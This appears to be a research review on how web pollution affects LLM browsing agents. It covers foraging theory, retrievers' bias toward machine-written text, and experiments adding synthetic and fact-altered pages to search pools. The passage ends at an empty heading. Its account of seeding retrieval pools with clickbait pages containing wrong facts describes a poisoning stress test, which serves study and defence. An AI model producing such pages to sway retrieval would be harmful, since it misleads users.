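Information foraging theory predicts that a searcher who can find enough good pages should skip poor ones, however common the poor ones are. This rule assumes that skipping an item takes no effort, but an agent uses tokens to scan every title and snippet, so each extra poor result makes good ones take more tokens to find. Suppose that scanning a result takes 100 tokens, reading a page takes 2,000, and a poor page gives a fifth of the gain of a good one. Getting the gain of one good page from poor pages then takes 10,000 tokens of reading. A good page takes 2,000 tokens plus the scanning needed to find it, so skipping poor pages remains better until fewer than one result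 in 80 is good. Pages with no value are never worth reading, however rare good pages become.

Scanned results also use up space in the agent's input, which may matter more than the cost of the tokens. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 600 recorded runs of research agents in real use and measured how often agents used a page that a search had turned up. When agents had 6 to 12 chances left to open a page, they used 11.5% of the pages that arrived among the first 5 to 15 addresses and 3.0% of those that arrived after 250 or more. The pattern was similar with fewer or more chances left. The data do not separate useful results from useless ones, but they suggest that a long run of poor results can cause an agent to overlook a good one.

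The other assumption is that the forager recognises each type on sight. Stephens notes that types depend on the forager's perception. A harmless species and the poisonous one it mimics are a single type to a predator that can't tell them apart. Similarly, an accurate biography and a false one with the same sober title are one type to an agent that sees only titles. The agent can open or skip such pages, but it can't choose only the accurate ones. The abundance of false pages then matters, because each additional one lowers the average value of the combined type.

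Tests on animals have only partly supported the diet model. Stephens reports that in one tabulation, animals tended to prefer the more profitable prey, as the model predicts, in more than 75% of the relevant studies. Studies disagreed on whether a prey type's own abundance matters. The prediction that a forager either always or never takes a given type consistently failed. Stephens attributes this to the model's fragility, since even slight randomness in an animal's choices removes the all-or-nothing pattern. Language models usually pick their next words partly at random, so an agent would probably also open a poor page now and then.

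### How a searcher judges a page before reading it

Information scent is the theory's term for the cues, such as a title, snippet or address, that a searcher uses to estimate a page's value before opening it. Pirolli and Card (1999) modelled scent, patches and diet in *Information foraging*. Fu and Pirolli (2007) turned scent into a formula in *SNIF-ACT* and used it to simulate people browsing the web.

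In their example, a person wants to find medical treatments for cancer and sees a link whose text includes the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam". None of these words appears in the goal, but they often occur near words that do. The simulation adds up those associations. For a goal *G* and a link *L*, the scent is

$$IS(G,L) = \sum_{i \in G}\;\sum_{j \in L} W_j\, S_{ji}$$

Here $S_{ji}$ measures how much more often the link word *j* and the goal word *i* occur together in a large body of text than they would by chance. $W_j$ is the attention the reader gives to each word. It shrinks as the link gets longer, so adding words can't raise a link's scent without limit.

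Fu and Pirolli compared an early version of their model with detailed recordings of 8 people doing two search tasks, and a later version with data from 74 people. The later version evaluates links one at a time and settles for one that seems good enough. It matched the 74 people's choices better than both the early version and a model that chose links only by their position on the page. The simulation also reproduced when people left a site. Scent therefore describes human browsing fairly well, at least on web pages from before 2007.

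The formula measures word association, not whether a page is true. The answer to the basketball question is Steve Nash, but a page that wrongly credits Allen Iverson with back-to-back MVP awards would probably have a stronger scent than a plain biography of Nash, because the false page contains the words the agent is looking for. Content farms have always chosen their words to match what people search for, and language models make this cheaper. Scent is useful only if the words an agent sees before opening a page are good evidence of what the page contains.

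### What weak scent costs

A simple model shows how much depends on these cues. The figures are an illustration, not measurements. Scanning a result costs 100 tokens, reading a page costs 2,000, and a share *p* of the pages is useless. An agent with perfect cues scans 1/(1 − *p*) results for each useful page and reads only that page:

$$\text{cost with perfect cues} = \frac{100}{1-p} + 2{,}000$$

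An agent with no cues has to read everything that it scans:

$$\text{cost with no cues} = \frac{2{,}100}{1-p}$$

Real cues fall between these extremes. The middle column below is for an agent that opens 90% of the useful pages it scans and 20% of the useless ones.

| Share of useless pages | Perfect cues | Fairly good cues | No cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,100 | 2,111 | 2,100 |
| 50% | 2,200 | 2,667 | 4,200 |
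| 80% | 2,500 | 4,333 | 10,500 |

The values are tokens per useful page. When half of the pages are useless, an agent without cues uses nearly twice as many tokens as one with perfect cues. At 80%, it uses more than four times as many. The middle column rises because useless pages outnumber useful ones by four to one at *p* = 0.8, so even a modest rate of mistakes adds many tokens. The loss from leaving a list at the wrong time was at most 6% in the earlier example. According to this model, an agent on a polluted web should therefore put more effort into judging pages before it reads them than into choosing exactly when to leave a list.

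Longer snippets are one way to do so. If each result came with 500 tokens of text instead of 100, and this made the cues perfect, finding a useful page would take 4,500 tokens at *p* = 0.8. That is far fewer than the 10,500 needed with no cues but slightly more than the 4,333 needed with fairly good ones. Longer snippets therefore save tokens only where short ones are misleading.

In He's recorded runs, the median agent turned up 126.5 different addresses and opened 8, about one in sixteen. If scanning each result took 100 tokens, as in the model, an agent would use about 1,600 tokens on scanning for every page it opened, nearly as many as it would use to read the page. This ratio doesn't measure the share of useless pages, because an agent also skips good pages it doesn't need.

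Some evidence suggests that weak scent makes searching take more effort for people. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), a study of how blind people get help with technology, reports that users of accessibility forums faced vague link labels, inconsistent terms and replies that ran together with quoted text. These problems made it hard to tell where an answer might be and forced users into laborious ways of searching. The forums were badly organised, though, and did not contain pages designed to look better than they were.

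### When a forager cannot measure its intake

The calculations so far assume that the agent can tell what it has gained from a page after reading it. This is roughly true of an animal, which is hungry in the evening if it spends the day on worthless food, and can then feed somewhere else. An agent that reads a convincing false answer has no signal equivalent to hunger, so it may treat the question as answered and stop searching.

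Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, distinguish the value a forager expects from the value it gets, and note that foraging is efficient only when the two match. In their account, the forager discovers any difference after entering a patch and adjusts its expectations for next time. A fluent but false page prevents this correction because it still looks valuable after the agent has read it.

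Extending the earlier example shows how the leaving rule can then make things worse. Suppose half the patches an agent reaches are sites full of invented material, which seem to hold twice as much information as honest sites because they aren't limited to what actually happened. An agent that applies the marginal value theorem to its apparent gains would spend 2.81 thousand tokens on each invented site and 1.43 thousand on each honest one. It leaves honest sites earlier than it would on a clean web because the invented ones raise its estimate of the average rate of gain. It appears to gain 0.245 units per thousand tokens but really gains 0.062. An agent that recognised invented sites on arrival and left at once would spend 3.01 thousand tokens on each honest site and gain 0.111 units per thousand tokens, almost twice the first agent's real gain.

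This error occurs only if false pages are concentrated in certain places, as they would be on a site set up to deceive. If they were spread evenly over all lists, the apparent gain would be the same everywhere and the agent would leave each list at the right time, though it would still overestimate how much it knew. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the agent could discover some of the errors when a later page contradicted an earlier one.

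The leaving rule also assumes that the forager knows the average rate for its whole environment. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes artificial foragers that learned an internal model of a simulated world through trial and error. They behaved much as the theorem predicts but tended to stay in a patch too long. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the theorem assumes complete information. A browsing agent knows even less, since its only sample of the web is often the few searches it has just made.

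Designers can avoid the problem by choosing a fixed cut-off. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026), a controller orders an agent in training to stop searching once the usefulness of its results has stayed below a set threshold for several consecutive steps. By the theorem's logic, the right threshold depends on the environment. In the example, it is 0.159 on a clean web and 0.079 when every list is half as informative. An agent that kept the old threshold in the poorer environment would leave each list after 0.91 instead of 2.29, and its rate of gain would be 21% below the best possible. The comparison is loose because the controller ends the whole search instead of sending the agent to another list.

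Finally, the theorem describes a forager that goes on feeding indefinitely, but a browsing agent often needs a single fact. For the question about Nash, reading about other players can rule them out but can't supply the answer, and once the agent has found and checked the right page, further reading has almost no value. A smooth gain curve better suits a long report on an open question, since each new source can add something. Pirolli and Card partly allowed for this by insisting that the value of information depends on the task.

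### Foraging theory applied to chatbots and agents

Most research on foraging and language models concerns the people who use the models. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour compare two people who want to learn about mutual funds, one through a search engine and one through ChatGPT. The search engine user chooses among many links by scent, while the ChatGPT user sees only one answer and so can't tell whether a better one was available. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that trust in the chatbot, based on reputation and experience, takes the place of scent. They also expect chatbot users to encounter a narrower range of views. They call their paper a thought experiment and say its hypotheses are unverified.

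Their argument also implies that if the web becomes more polluted, users may still trust a chatbot that searches it as much as before. The chatbot sees the titles and snippets, but users see only the finished answer, so the weak cues that might have warned someone browsing never reach them.

In *Information Farming*, Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue that people are moving from gathering information to growing it. A user "plants" a prompt, asks for more detail, "weeds" out invented citations and errors, and harvests the result without travelling from patch to patch. They expect this to give higher yields for less effort, and hypothesise that it will increasingly replace foraging. When the chatbot answers from web pages, however, the agent still has to travel between patches. The user also has to recognise errors in fluent text to weed them out, which pollution makes harder.

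Some developers have built the theory into agents. Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, observe that people remember where the scent ran out and do not go back. Their agent keeps a list of dead ends, with the address and cause of each failure, so that it does not try them again. It completed about 89% of 66 difficult tasks on a website navigation benchmark. That score reflects the whole system, including its vision software and its division of work among several models, so it does not show how much the list contributed. The list also covers only failures that the agent notices, so it would miss a false page that reads well. *Scent of Knowledge* (2025) goes further and trains an agent on foraging ideas. Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues (2026), in *Not Worth Another Token*, cut an agent's costs by discarding results that add little to what it already has.

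None of this work tests the predictions about pollution by varying the share of useless or repetitive pages and recording how an agent's stay changes. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour ran no experiment on them, Azzopardi and Roegiest offer a perspective, and the SuperBrowser benchmark measures whether an agent can operate websites. Researchers have only recently been able to observe how commercial agents search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) covers conversations of more than 600 users with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with full records of each search, and describes itself as the first analysis of its kind across leading commercial systems. Records like these could show how many results an agent reads before it searches again. To test the leaving rule, an experimenter would also need to control the pages. The theory predicts shorter stays when results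 are more repetitive and longer stays when they are harder to reach, so an experiment could vary each separately.

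## Do search systems place machine-written pages higher?

An agent reads mostly what its ranker puts near the top. If the ranker has source bias, a preference for machine-written text over human text with the same meaning, machine-written pages would make up a larger share of what the agent sees than of the pages available to the ranker, even before the agent judges any of them. Many rankers show this bias in experiments that compare two versions of the same text. However, machine-written articles appear to be scarcer in Google's results than among new articles on the web.

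### The paired test

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) coined the term "source bias" and devised the usual test for it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They started with two human-written collections, 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Both come with questions and a record of which documents answer them. The team had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrite every document without seeing the questions, then pooled the rewrites with the originals. As a result, each question had two equally good answers, the original document and its rewrite.

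The comparison is fair only if the rewriting kept the meaning. The researchers checked 50 pairs from each collection without knowing who had written which version. They judged both versions equally relevant to the question in every SciFact pair and in 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. The rankers also did about equally well when they searched the human collection alone as when they searched the machine collection alone.

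For each version, the table shows the percentage of SciFact questions for which a correct document came first.

| Ranker | Human version first | Machine version first | Relative Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |
| TAS-B (embeddings) | 20.0% | 31.7% | −45.3% |
| ANCE (embeddings) | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47.0% |
| BM25, then the reranker monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

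The last column is the gap between the human score *H* and the machine score *M*, divided by their average:

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{H - M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H + M)} \times 100\%$$

Negative values mean that machine text ranked higher. BM25 favoured the human versions, and the embedding rankers favoured the machine versions. The reranker had the largest bias, putting the machine version first twice as often as the human one. When the team used ChatGPT's rewrites instead of Llama 2's, BM25 favoured neither version, but monoT5 still strongly favoured the machine text.

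The gap shrinks when more results are counted. For ANCE, relative Δ falls from −47% at the first position to −14% over the first five results, probably because the other version often ranks just below the first. An agent that reads all five results may therefore see both versions, but one that opens only the top page will get the machine-written version more often.

### Does predictable text rank higher?

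Dai and colleagues suggested that neural rankers favour machine text because the rankers resemble the models that write it. Both are usually Transformers trained in similar ways on large amounts of text. The team did not test this explanation directly, but found that the machine versions had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model could predict their words more easily.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested whether predictability itself raises a document's score. They had Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and the retrieval model ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, and score was below −0.8 in all three collections. These correlations compare averages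 at each temperature, so they hide the variation among individual documents.

The team then estimated the size of the effect with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity *P* from its source *S*, which is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. The second predicts the ranker's score *R* from that predicted perplexity. Because *S* has only two values, the resulting coefficient reduces to a ratio of differences in averages:

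$$\beta_2 = \frac{\bar R_{\text{machine}} - \bar R_{\text{human}}}{\bar P_{\text{machine}} - \bar P_{\text{human}}}$$

The estimate's numerator is the source bias, so if machine versions scored higher for another reason, such as being shorter, this method would still attribute the whole difference to perplexity. The estimated effect of perplexity was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of ranker and collection, but for only one of six rankers on a collection of scientific papers.

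Wang and colleagues also show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, changing a document's embedding to make the text more predictable raises its relevance score. This would mean that rankers built on better language models rank better but are also more biased. The assumptions are strong, though. One is that training a ranker doesn't change how the original model links embeddings to words.

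Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether the bias comes from machine-written text being more predictable. They measured each document's perplexity with the ranker's own network and counted how often the more predictable version in a pair also got the higher relevance score. If predictability drove the ranking, this should happen in well over 50% of pairs. The share was close to 50% or below it for every ranker and collection, and as low as 42% for Contriever on SciFact. Predictability may still contribute a little, but these results make it a poor explanation for most of the bias.

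### What training on relevance labels teaches

All four embedding rankers that Dai and colleagues tested had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search questions in which people marked passages that answer them. Xion and Nejdl therefore compared rankers with and without that training. Contriever favoured the human version without it (+19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on the Wikipedia passages) and the machine-written version with it (−25.5% and −22.6%). The architecture was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the bias alone.

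The style of the training text mattered too. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, its relative Δ on that collection was +96.4%, but it was −49.7% when they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages. Some of their other training runs are weaker evidence because they damaged the rankers. After training on MS MARCO, one ranker put a correct document first for fewer than 10% of SciFact questions, down from 46%.

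Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a larger test with 13 embedding rankers and 14 collections of paired text. They scored the first five results by who wrote them:

$$\Delta\text{NDSR@5} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is +1 if the result at position *i* is human-written and −1 if it is machine-written, and higher positions have more weight. If the first, third and fourth results are machine-written, the score is −0.31.

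The five rankers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of ranker and collection. The effect was modest, with average scores between −0.099 and −0.115. Half of each pool is machine-written, so a score of −0.10 means that machine text takes about 55% of the top five places, weighted by position.

The other rankers did not all favour the same kind of text. Among the general-purpose embedding models, GTE favoured machine text on 13 collections and BCE favoured human text on 12. SimCSE, which learns without relevance labels, favoured human text on 13. After the team trained it on MS MARCO, it favoured machine text on 13 and was neutral on the remaining one. But on one collection, the same training nearly eliminated Contriever's strong preference for machine text (−0.273 before, −0.004 after).

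Length accounts for some of the effect. The machine versions were usually shorter than the originals, and embedding rankers tend to favour short passages. When Huang, Bi and colleagues had another model write versions longer than the human ones, the five label-trained rankers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the average preference shrank by more than half, from about −0.10 to −0.05.

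### How a style becomes a sign of relevance

Huang, Bi and colleagues looked for the source of the preference by comparing the MS MARCO passages that people had marked as relevant with the rest of the collection. The marked passages were more predictable and used slightly more specific words. Machine-written versions differ from human-written ones in the same two ways, so a ranker that learns to recognise passages like the marked ones will tend to give machine text higher scores.

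They also derive this result from the standard training method, which shows the ranker a question with one right passage and several wrong ones. Let *m* stand for a passage's meaning and *a* for its surface features, such as fluency. The best possible score is then, up to a term that depends only on the question *q*,

$$s^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}(m \mid q)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(m \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}(a \mid q, m)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q, m)}$$

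The first part raises the score of passages with the right meaning. The second part is zero only if right and wrong passages with the same meaning are equally likely to have a given style. If smooth prose were twice as common among the right ones as among the wrong ones, a smooth passage would score log 2, or about 0.69, higher for any question.

If this is right, the bias should shrink when the wrong passages in training have the same style as the right ones. The team tested this by training one kind of ranker in three ways. In the first, the wrong passages were the right answers to other questions, so both kinds came from the marked set, and the average score was −0.023. The score was −0.097 when they added one wrong passage per question from the general collection, and −0.109 when they used only wrong passages from that collection. The order fits the explanation, although the paper notes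 that changing the wrong passages also changes how hard they are to tell from the right ones.

*Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) supports the same mechanism without relying on tests of machine-written text. In one experiment, the researchers added a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. Rankers trained on this set had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the tag. BM25, which does not learn from labels, was unaffected.

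They then found that three widely used embedding rankers all ranked some documents higher regardless of the question. The favoured documents tended to be complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics, while niche, fragmentary or highly technical ones did worse. Language models often write in the favoured style, so a thorough machine-written overview could well outrank a short note from a specialist. That is an inference, because the study did not compare human and machine authors.

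### When the agent writes the query

BM25's preference for human text may not help browsing agents, because that preference depends on who writes the query. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested BM25 and three other word-matching methods on eight collections that a Llama 3 model had rewritten, and on a set of questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered. The methods favoured human documents when people had written the queries, but machine documents when GPT-4 had rephrased them.

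Their explanation is that word-matching rankers rank documents higher when their words are distributed like those of the query. In all nine datasets, the models used a narrower range of rare words than people did. In eight of them, the models also used the 2,000 most common words more evenly.

A browsing agent writes its own queries, so its word-matching searches may slightly favour machine text. But GPT-4's rephrasings were full questions, while agents often search with keywords and quoted phrases. A query such as `"1996 NBA draft" MVP guard` would look much the same whether a person or an agent wrote it, so the effect on real agents could be smaller.

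### Corrections and what they cost

Dai and colleagues proposed a correction during training. They add a penalty whenever the ranker scores the machine version of a document above the human one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha \sum \max\{0,\; \hat r(q, d^{\text{machine}}) - \hat r(q, d^{\text{human}})\}$$

As α increased, the preference moved from machine text to human text. Ranking quality on the human-only SciFact collection held steady or improved. The test covered two rankers on one small collection, and the method requires retraining.

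The correction from Wang and colleagues leaves the ranker as it is and adjusts its scores afterwards:

$$\tilde R = \hat R - \beta_2 P$$

Because β₂ is usually negative, this adjustment raises the scores of less predictable documents. If β₂ were −0.96, each extra point of perplexity would add 0.96 to a document's score. The team estimated β₂ from only 128 training examples. With the adjustment, ranking quality on a standard 100-point measure fell by less than two points, or rose, in 17 of 18 tests. In the remaining test, which used a BERT ranker on a collection about COVID-19, it fell from 53.7 to 45.9.

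The effect on bias varied much more. On general web questions, ANCE's bias went from −21% to +35%, a larger bias in the other direction. On the COVID-19 collection, TAS-B's bias shrank from −73% to −37%. The formula uses perplexity, not authorship, so it also lowers the relative scores of plain, predictable pages that people wrote.

Huang, Bi and colleagues tried two corrections. The first is the training method described above, which uses only other questions' right answers as wrong passages. Compared with the standard method, it reduced the bias by about three-quarters but lowered average ranking quality from 49.3 to 47.5. Quality fell by six to seven points on three of the 14 collections and rose slightly on some others. The second correction finds the direction in which the embeddings of machine versions differ from those of human ones, and removes that component from every passage's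 embedding. This left between 13% and 68% of the bias, depending on the ranker. In a direct comparison on five collections, it left 51% on average, while the method from Wang and colleagues left 65%. The paper doesn't report how the second correction affected ranking quality.

Another approach is to adjust the model that writes the text so that rankers no longer favour its output. This would leave the ranker and its handling of human-written pages unchanged. But it works only if publishers cooperate, and content farms have little reason to, since they benefit from a higher rank.

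Whether to correct source bias depends on the goal. In the paired test, both versions answer the question equally well, so placing the machine's version first does not make an agent's answer less accurate. Dai and colleagues point out that a searcher may not care who wrote a good page, but that the bias matters to authors who depend on being found. The bias would also reduce accuracy wherever machine text was less reliable than the human text it displaced.

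### What happens in live search results

Evidence from live search suggests that machine-written pages do not rank higher. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports Graphite's finding that machine-written articles made up about half of new articles but only 14% of those ranking in Google Search. They also tended to appear lower in the results. Among articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited, 18% were machine-written.

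These figures do not show that Google's ranker prefers human writing. Machine-written articles make up half of new articles, but search results also include older ones, most of them human-written. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text is more than twice as common on the least-linked sites as on the most-linked ones, so a search engine that ranks well-linked sites higher would show fewer machine-written pages even if it ignored how they were written.

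Ong found a near-zero correlation between machine text and citation order among pages Google had already selected. Authorship could still have influenced which pages Google selected, so this result does not show that authorship makes little difference.

A live search engine could favour the wording of machine-written pages without this being visible in its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the pages on a subject are machine-written and that the ranker's preference for their style raises their odds of being shown by 22%, which alone would raise their share of the results from 50% to 55%. Suppose also that these pages are on less established sites, which cuts their odds to a quarter of what they would otherwise be. They would then make up 23% of the results, compared with 20% without the style preference. An auditor who compared that 23% with the 50% of pages that are machine-written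 would conclude that the search engine disfavoured machine text.

Laboratory pairs and live rankings measure different things, so neither result refutes the other. Paired tests compare texts with the same meaning and exclude site reputation, links and visitor data, while live audits include all of these along with any difference in quality. Most of the paired tests also use text from older models such as Llama 2, and their rankers are public ones that may differ from those of commercial search engines. The experiment by Yu and colleagues falls between the two because it adds synthetic articles to real search results. A more direct test would be to publish matched human and machine versions on comparable sites and record where each ranked.

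The laboratory results apply most directly to agents that search a fixed collection, such as a company's internal documents, with an embedding ranker and a reranker. Those agents often have no links or visitor data to offset a bias toward a particular style.

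## What happens to answers when the synthetic pages are mostly accurate?

A ranker that favours machine-written pages does little harm to accuracy if those pages are right. Yu and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER added synthetic pages to real search results and found that the accuracy of answers barely changed, even when about 80% of the results were synthetic. Graphite found a different problem in simulations that used questions with no single right answer. When a model read pages made from its own earlier answers, its new answers became nearly identical to one another.

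### Adding synthetic pages to real search results

The experiment used the pages described earlier: ten Google results for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions with reference answers, and 20 content-farm articles per question that GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, had written by combining those results. In the first condition, the team added one of these articles per question in each of 20 rounds, raising their share of the pool from zero to 67%.

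In each round a ranker chose ten pages, GPT-5-nano wrote an answer that cited them, and the larger GPT-5-mini compared the answer with the reference. The team ran the sequence once with BM25 as the ranker and once with GPT-5-nano.

| Synthetic pages added | Pool share | BM25: exposure share | BM25: citation share | BM25: accuracy | Model ranker: exposure share | Model ranker: citation share | Model ranker: accuracy |
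|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

The early rankings favored synthetic pages more than the percentages suggest, because with only five synthetic pages in the pool, their exposure share could not exceed 50%. BM25's 43% means that, on average, 4.3 of the five synthetic pages reached the top ten, compared with 5.7 of the ten real pages. By the last round, a synthetic page had about a 40% chance of making the top ten, compared with 19% for a real page. The average list then held 1.9 real pages, compared with the 3.3 expected from random ranking.

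Source bias may explain part of this tilt, but the writing model had also tailored each article to one question and to the keywords that raise BM25 scores.

Synthetic pages made up a larger share of citations than of search results in every round, so the answering model added to the tilt toward them when it chose which pages to cite. The gap was widest early on with BM25, when synthetic pages made up 43% of the results and 56% of the citations.

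### Why accuracy held

The synthetic articles were more often correct than the pages they displaced. As described earlier, the judge rated 67% of them correct, against 52% of the real pages. If BM25 chose pages without regard to correctness, an average list held 5.2 correct pages at the start and 6.4 at the end:

$$10 \times (0.81 \times 0.67 + 0.19 \times 0.52) \approx 6.4$$

The answering model therefore had slightly better material in the last round than in the first. Two other experiments suggest that machine rewriting does little damage as long as the text still contains the answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, gave four small open models five Wikipedia articles for each of 2,391 questions. They then replaced the articles with versions that Llama 3.3 had paraphrased paragraph by paragraph. The paraphrases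 kept the answer in 99% of cases, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for all four models. With short extracts that kept the answer in only 53% of cases, accuracy fell by 21 to 22 points for three of the models.

*On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) reports that adding documents generated from existing ones can improve both search and question answering. For question answering, though, the experimenters gave the writing model passages they already knew to contain the answer, whereas a content farm has no guarantee that its sources do.

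In the NAVER result, accuracy stayed close to 70% even as correct pages became more common, probably because the articles restated what the ten real pages contained. If none of those pages answered a question, an article combining them probably did not answer it either, unless the writing model supplied the answer from memory.

*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) fits this account. Its experiments used invented facts, which no model could have memorised, and added further documents to the model's input. Documents in different genres raised accuracy by 7 to 25 percentage points more than exact copies did, and by 8 to 21 points more than paraphrases did. Varying the genre still helped when the added documents did not state the answer outright. Eight articles assembled from the same ten pages are closer to paraphrases than to independent documents, so they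 could keep accuracy steady without raising it much.

### When the added pages contain altered facts

In a second condition, Yu and colleagues replaced the content-farm articles with the pages described earlier that imitate abuse. GPT-5-nano wrote these pages as clickbait with some wrong names and numbers.

| Altered pages added | BM25: exposure share | BM25: citation share | BM25: accuracy | Model ranker: exposure share | Model ranker: accuracy |
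|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 14% | 0% | 67.9% | 0.02% | 66.6% |
| 10 | 24% | 0.1% | 66.8% | 0.01% | 69.0% |
| 20 | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% | 0.09% | 67.9% |

BM25 included about two altered pages in each list of ten, and the model ranker included almost none. The answering model rarely cited the altered pages it saw. Accuracy under BM25 still fell by 2.6 points, possibly because the altered pages displaced better ones or because the model used them without citing them.

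Some of the 2.6-point drop under BM25 could be chance. With the model ranker, altered pages filled only about 2 in 10,000 places in the ranked lists after five rounds, so the answering model was reading almost the same pages as at the start. Its accuracy still fell by 1.8 points, then rose by 2.4 points over the next five rounds. The drop under BM25 is only slightly larger than these swings, but it is more credible than a single low reading because accuracy fell at every measured step.

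BM25's exposure share also fell from 24% to 19% as the number of altered pages doubled. If page scores were fixed, the share could not have fallen, because adding altered pages can push real pages off the list but cannot bring them back. BM25 gives rarer words more weight, so the scores probably shifted as the pool filled with pages that used the same words.

Yu and colleagues credit the model ranker with detecting low-quality pages, but their design cannot show which features it detected. The altered pages had different facts from the content-farm articles, and they were also written in a clickbait style without source material. A ranker that penalised clickbait would produce the same results without recognising any errors. A page based on real sources with one number changed would be a harder test.

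### How far the NAVER result carries

In both conditions, the answering model may have been able to answer the questions without reading anything. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked GPT-3.5, a much older model, 1,000 MS MARCO questions about people, places and other named things without any passages. It answered 33% correctly on all five attempts and another 19% on at least one. Yu and colleagues report no score for GPT-5-nano without pages, so it is unknown how much of its 68% came from memory. Memory would help keep accuracy steady in both conditions, but it would not help with questions about this month's news.

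The team used small models to imitate the budgets of content farms and to keep the simulation affordable. The answering model replied after reading one fixed list of pages, whereas a browsing agent can search again. Each question had its own pool of at most 30 pages, and neither ranker had the links or visitor data that help keep little-known sites out of live search results.

Yu and colleagues use "retrieval collapse" to describe a two-stage process. Synthetic pages first come to dominate the results, a state they call "deceptively healthy", and this dominance then makes it easier for false pages to get in. Their experiment demonstrates the dominance but not that it leads to the second stage, because each condition started over from the same ten real pages. Testing that link would require adding altered pages to a pool already filled with content-farm articles.

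The team also describes the first stage as a collapse in source diversity, but it measured only who wrote the pages and did not compare the content of the pages or the answers. MS MARCO questions would be a poor test of variety in answers anyway, since most have one right answer that a good system should give every time.

### Feeding a model its own answers

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) is the academic version of the Graphite study that supplied the figures on ChatGPT's sources. It uses 1,019 questions that have more than one reasonable answer. Most ask for a comparison of named things, and the rest are broader.

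Each simulation began with real pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question in January 2026. A model read them and answered the question ten times. The experimenters removed the citations from an answer and had the model expand it into an online article, telling it not to change the answer. The result is a self-authored page, which is made from a model's own answer and which the same model later retrieves. The model then answered the question ten more times with self-authored pages among its sources, and the cycle repeated.

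The pages entered in one of three ways:

- In "Replace All", ten new articles took the place of every source after each round, for 10 rounds.
- In "Replace One", a single new article took the place of one original source in each round, for 20 rounds.
- In "Search", the originals stayed in a pool that grew by one article per round, and a search system picked the ten most relevant excerpts, for up to 30 rounds.

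Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed if all ten answers in a round named exactly the same things. For broader questions, they sampled ten pairs of answers and counted the question as collapsed if a model judged every pair to be paraphrases. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before any self-authored page appeared, and in the last.

| Simulation and model | Comparison questions: first round → last | Broader questions: first round → last |
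|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 (larger set) | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

Overall, 1,216 of the 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The larger set supplied 844 of those runs, so the total mostly reflects the Search design, which is the most realistic of the three and has the lowest collapse rates.

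For the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?", GPT-5.2 at first named Kai Cenat in all ten answers and Squeezie in two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Ninja, whom the model had often named at the start, no longer appeared, and xQc had risen from half of the answers to all of them. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. The final list therefore depended partly on which answers the model happened to give early on.

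### Why the answers converge so fast

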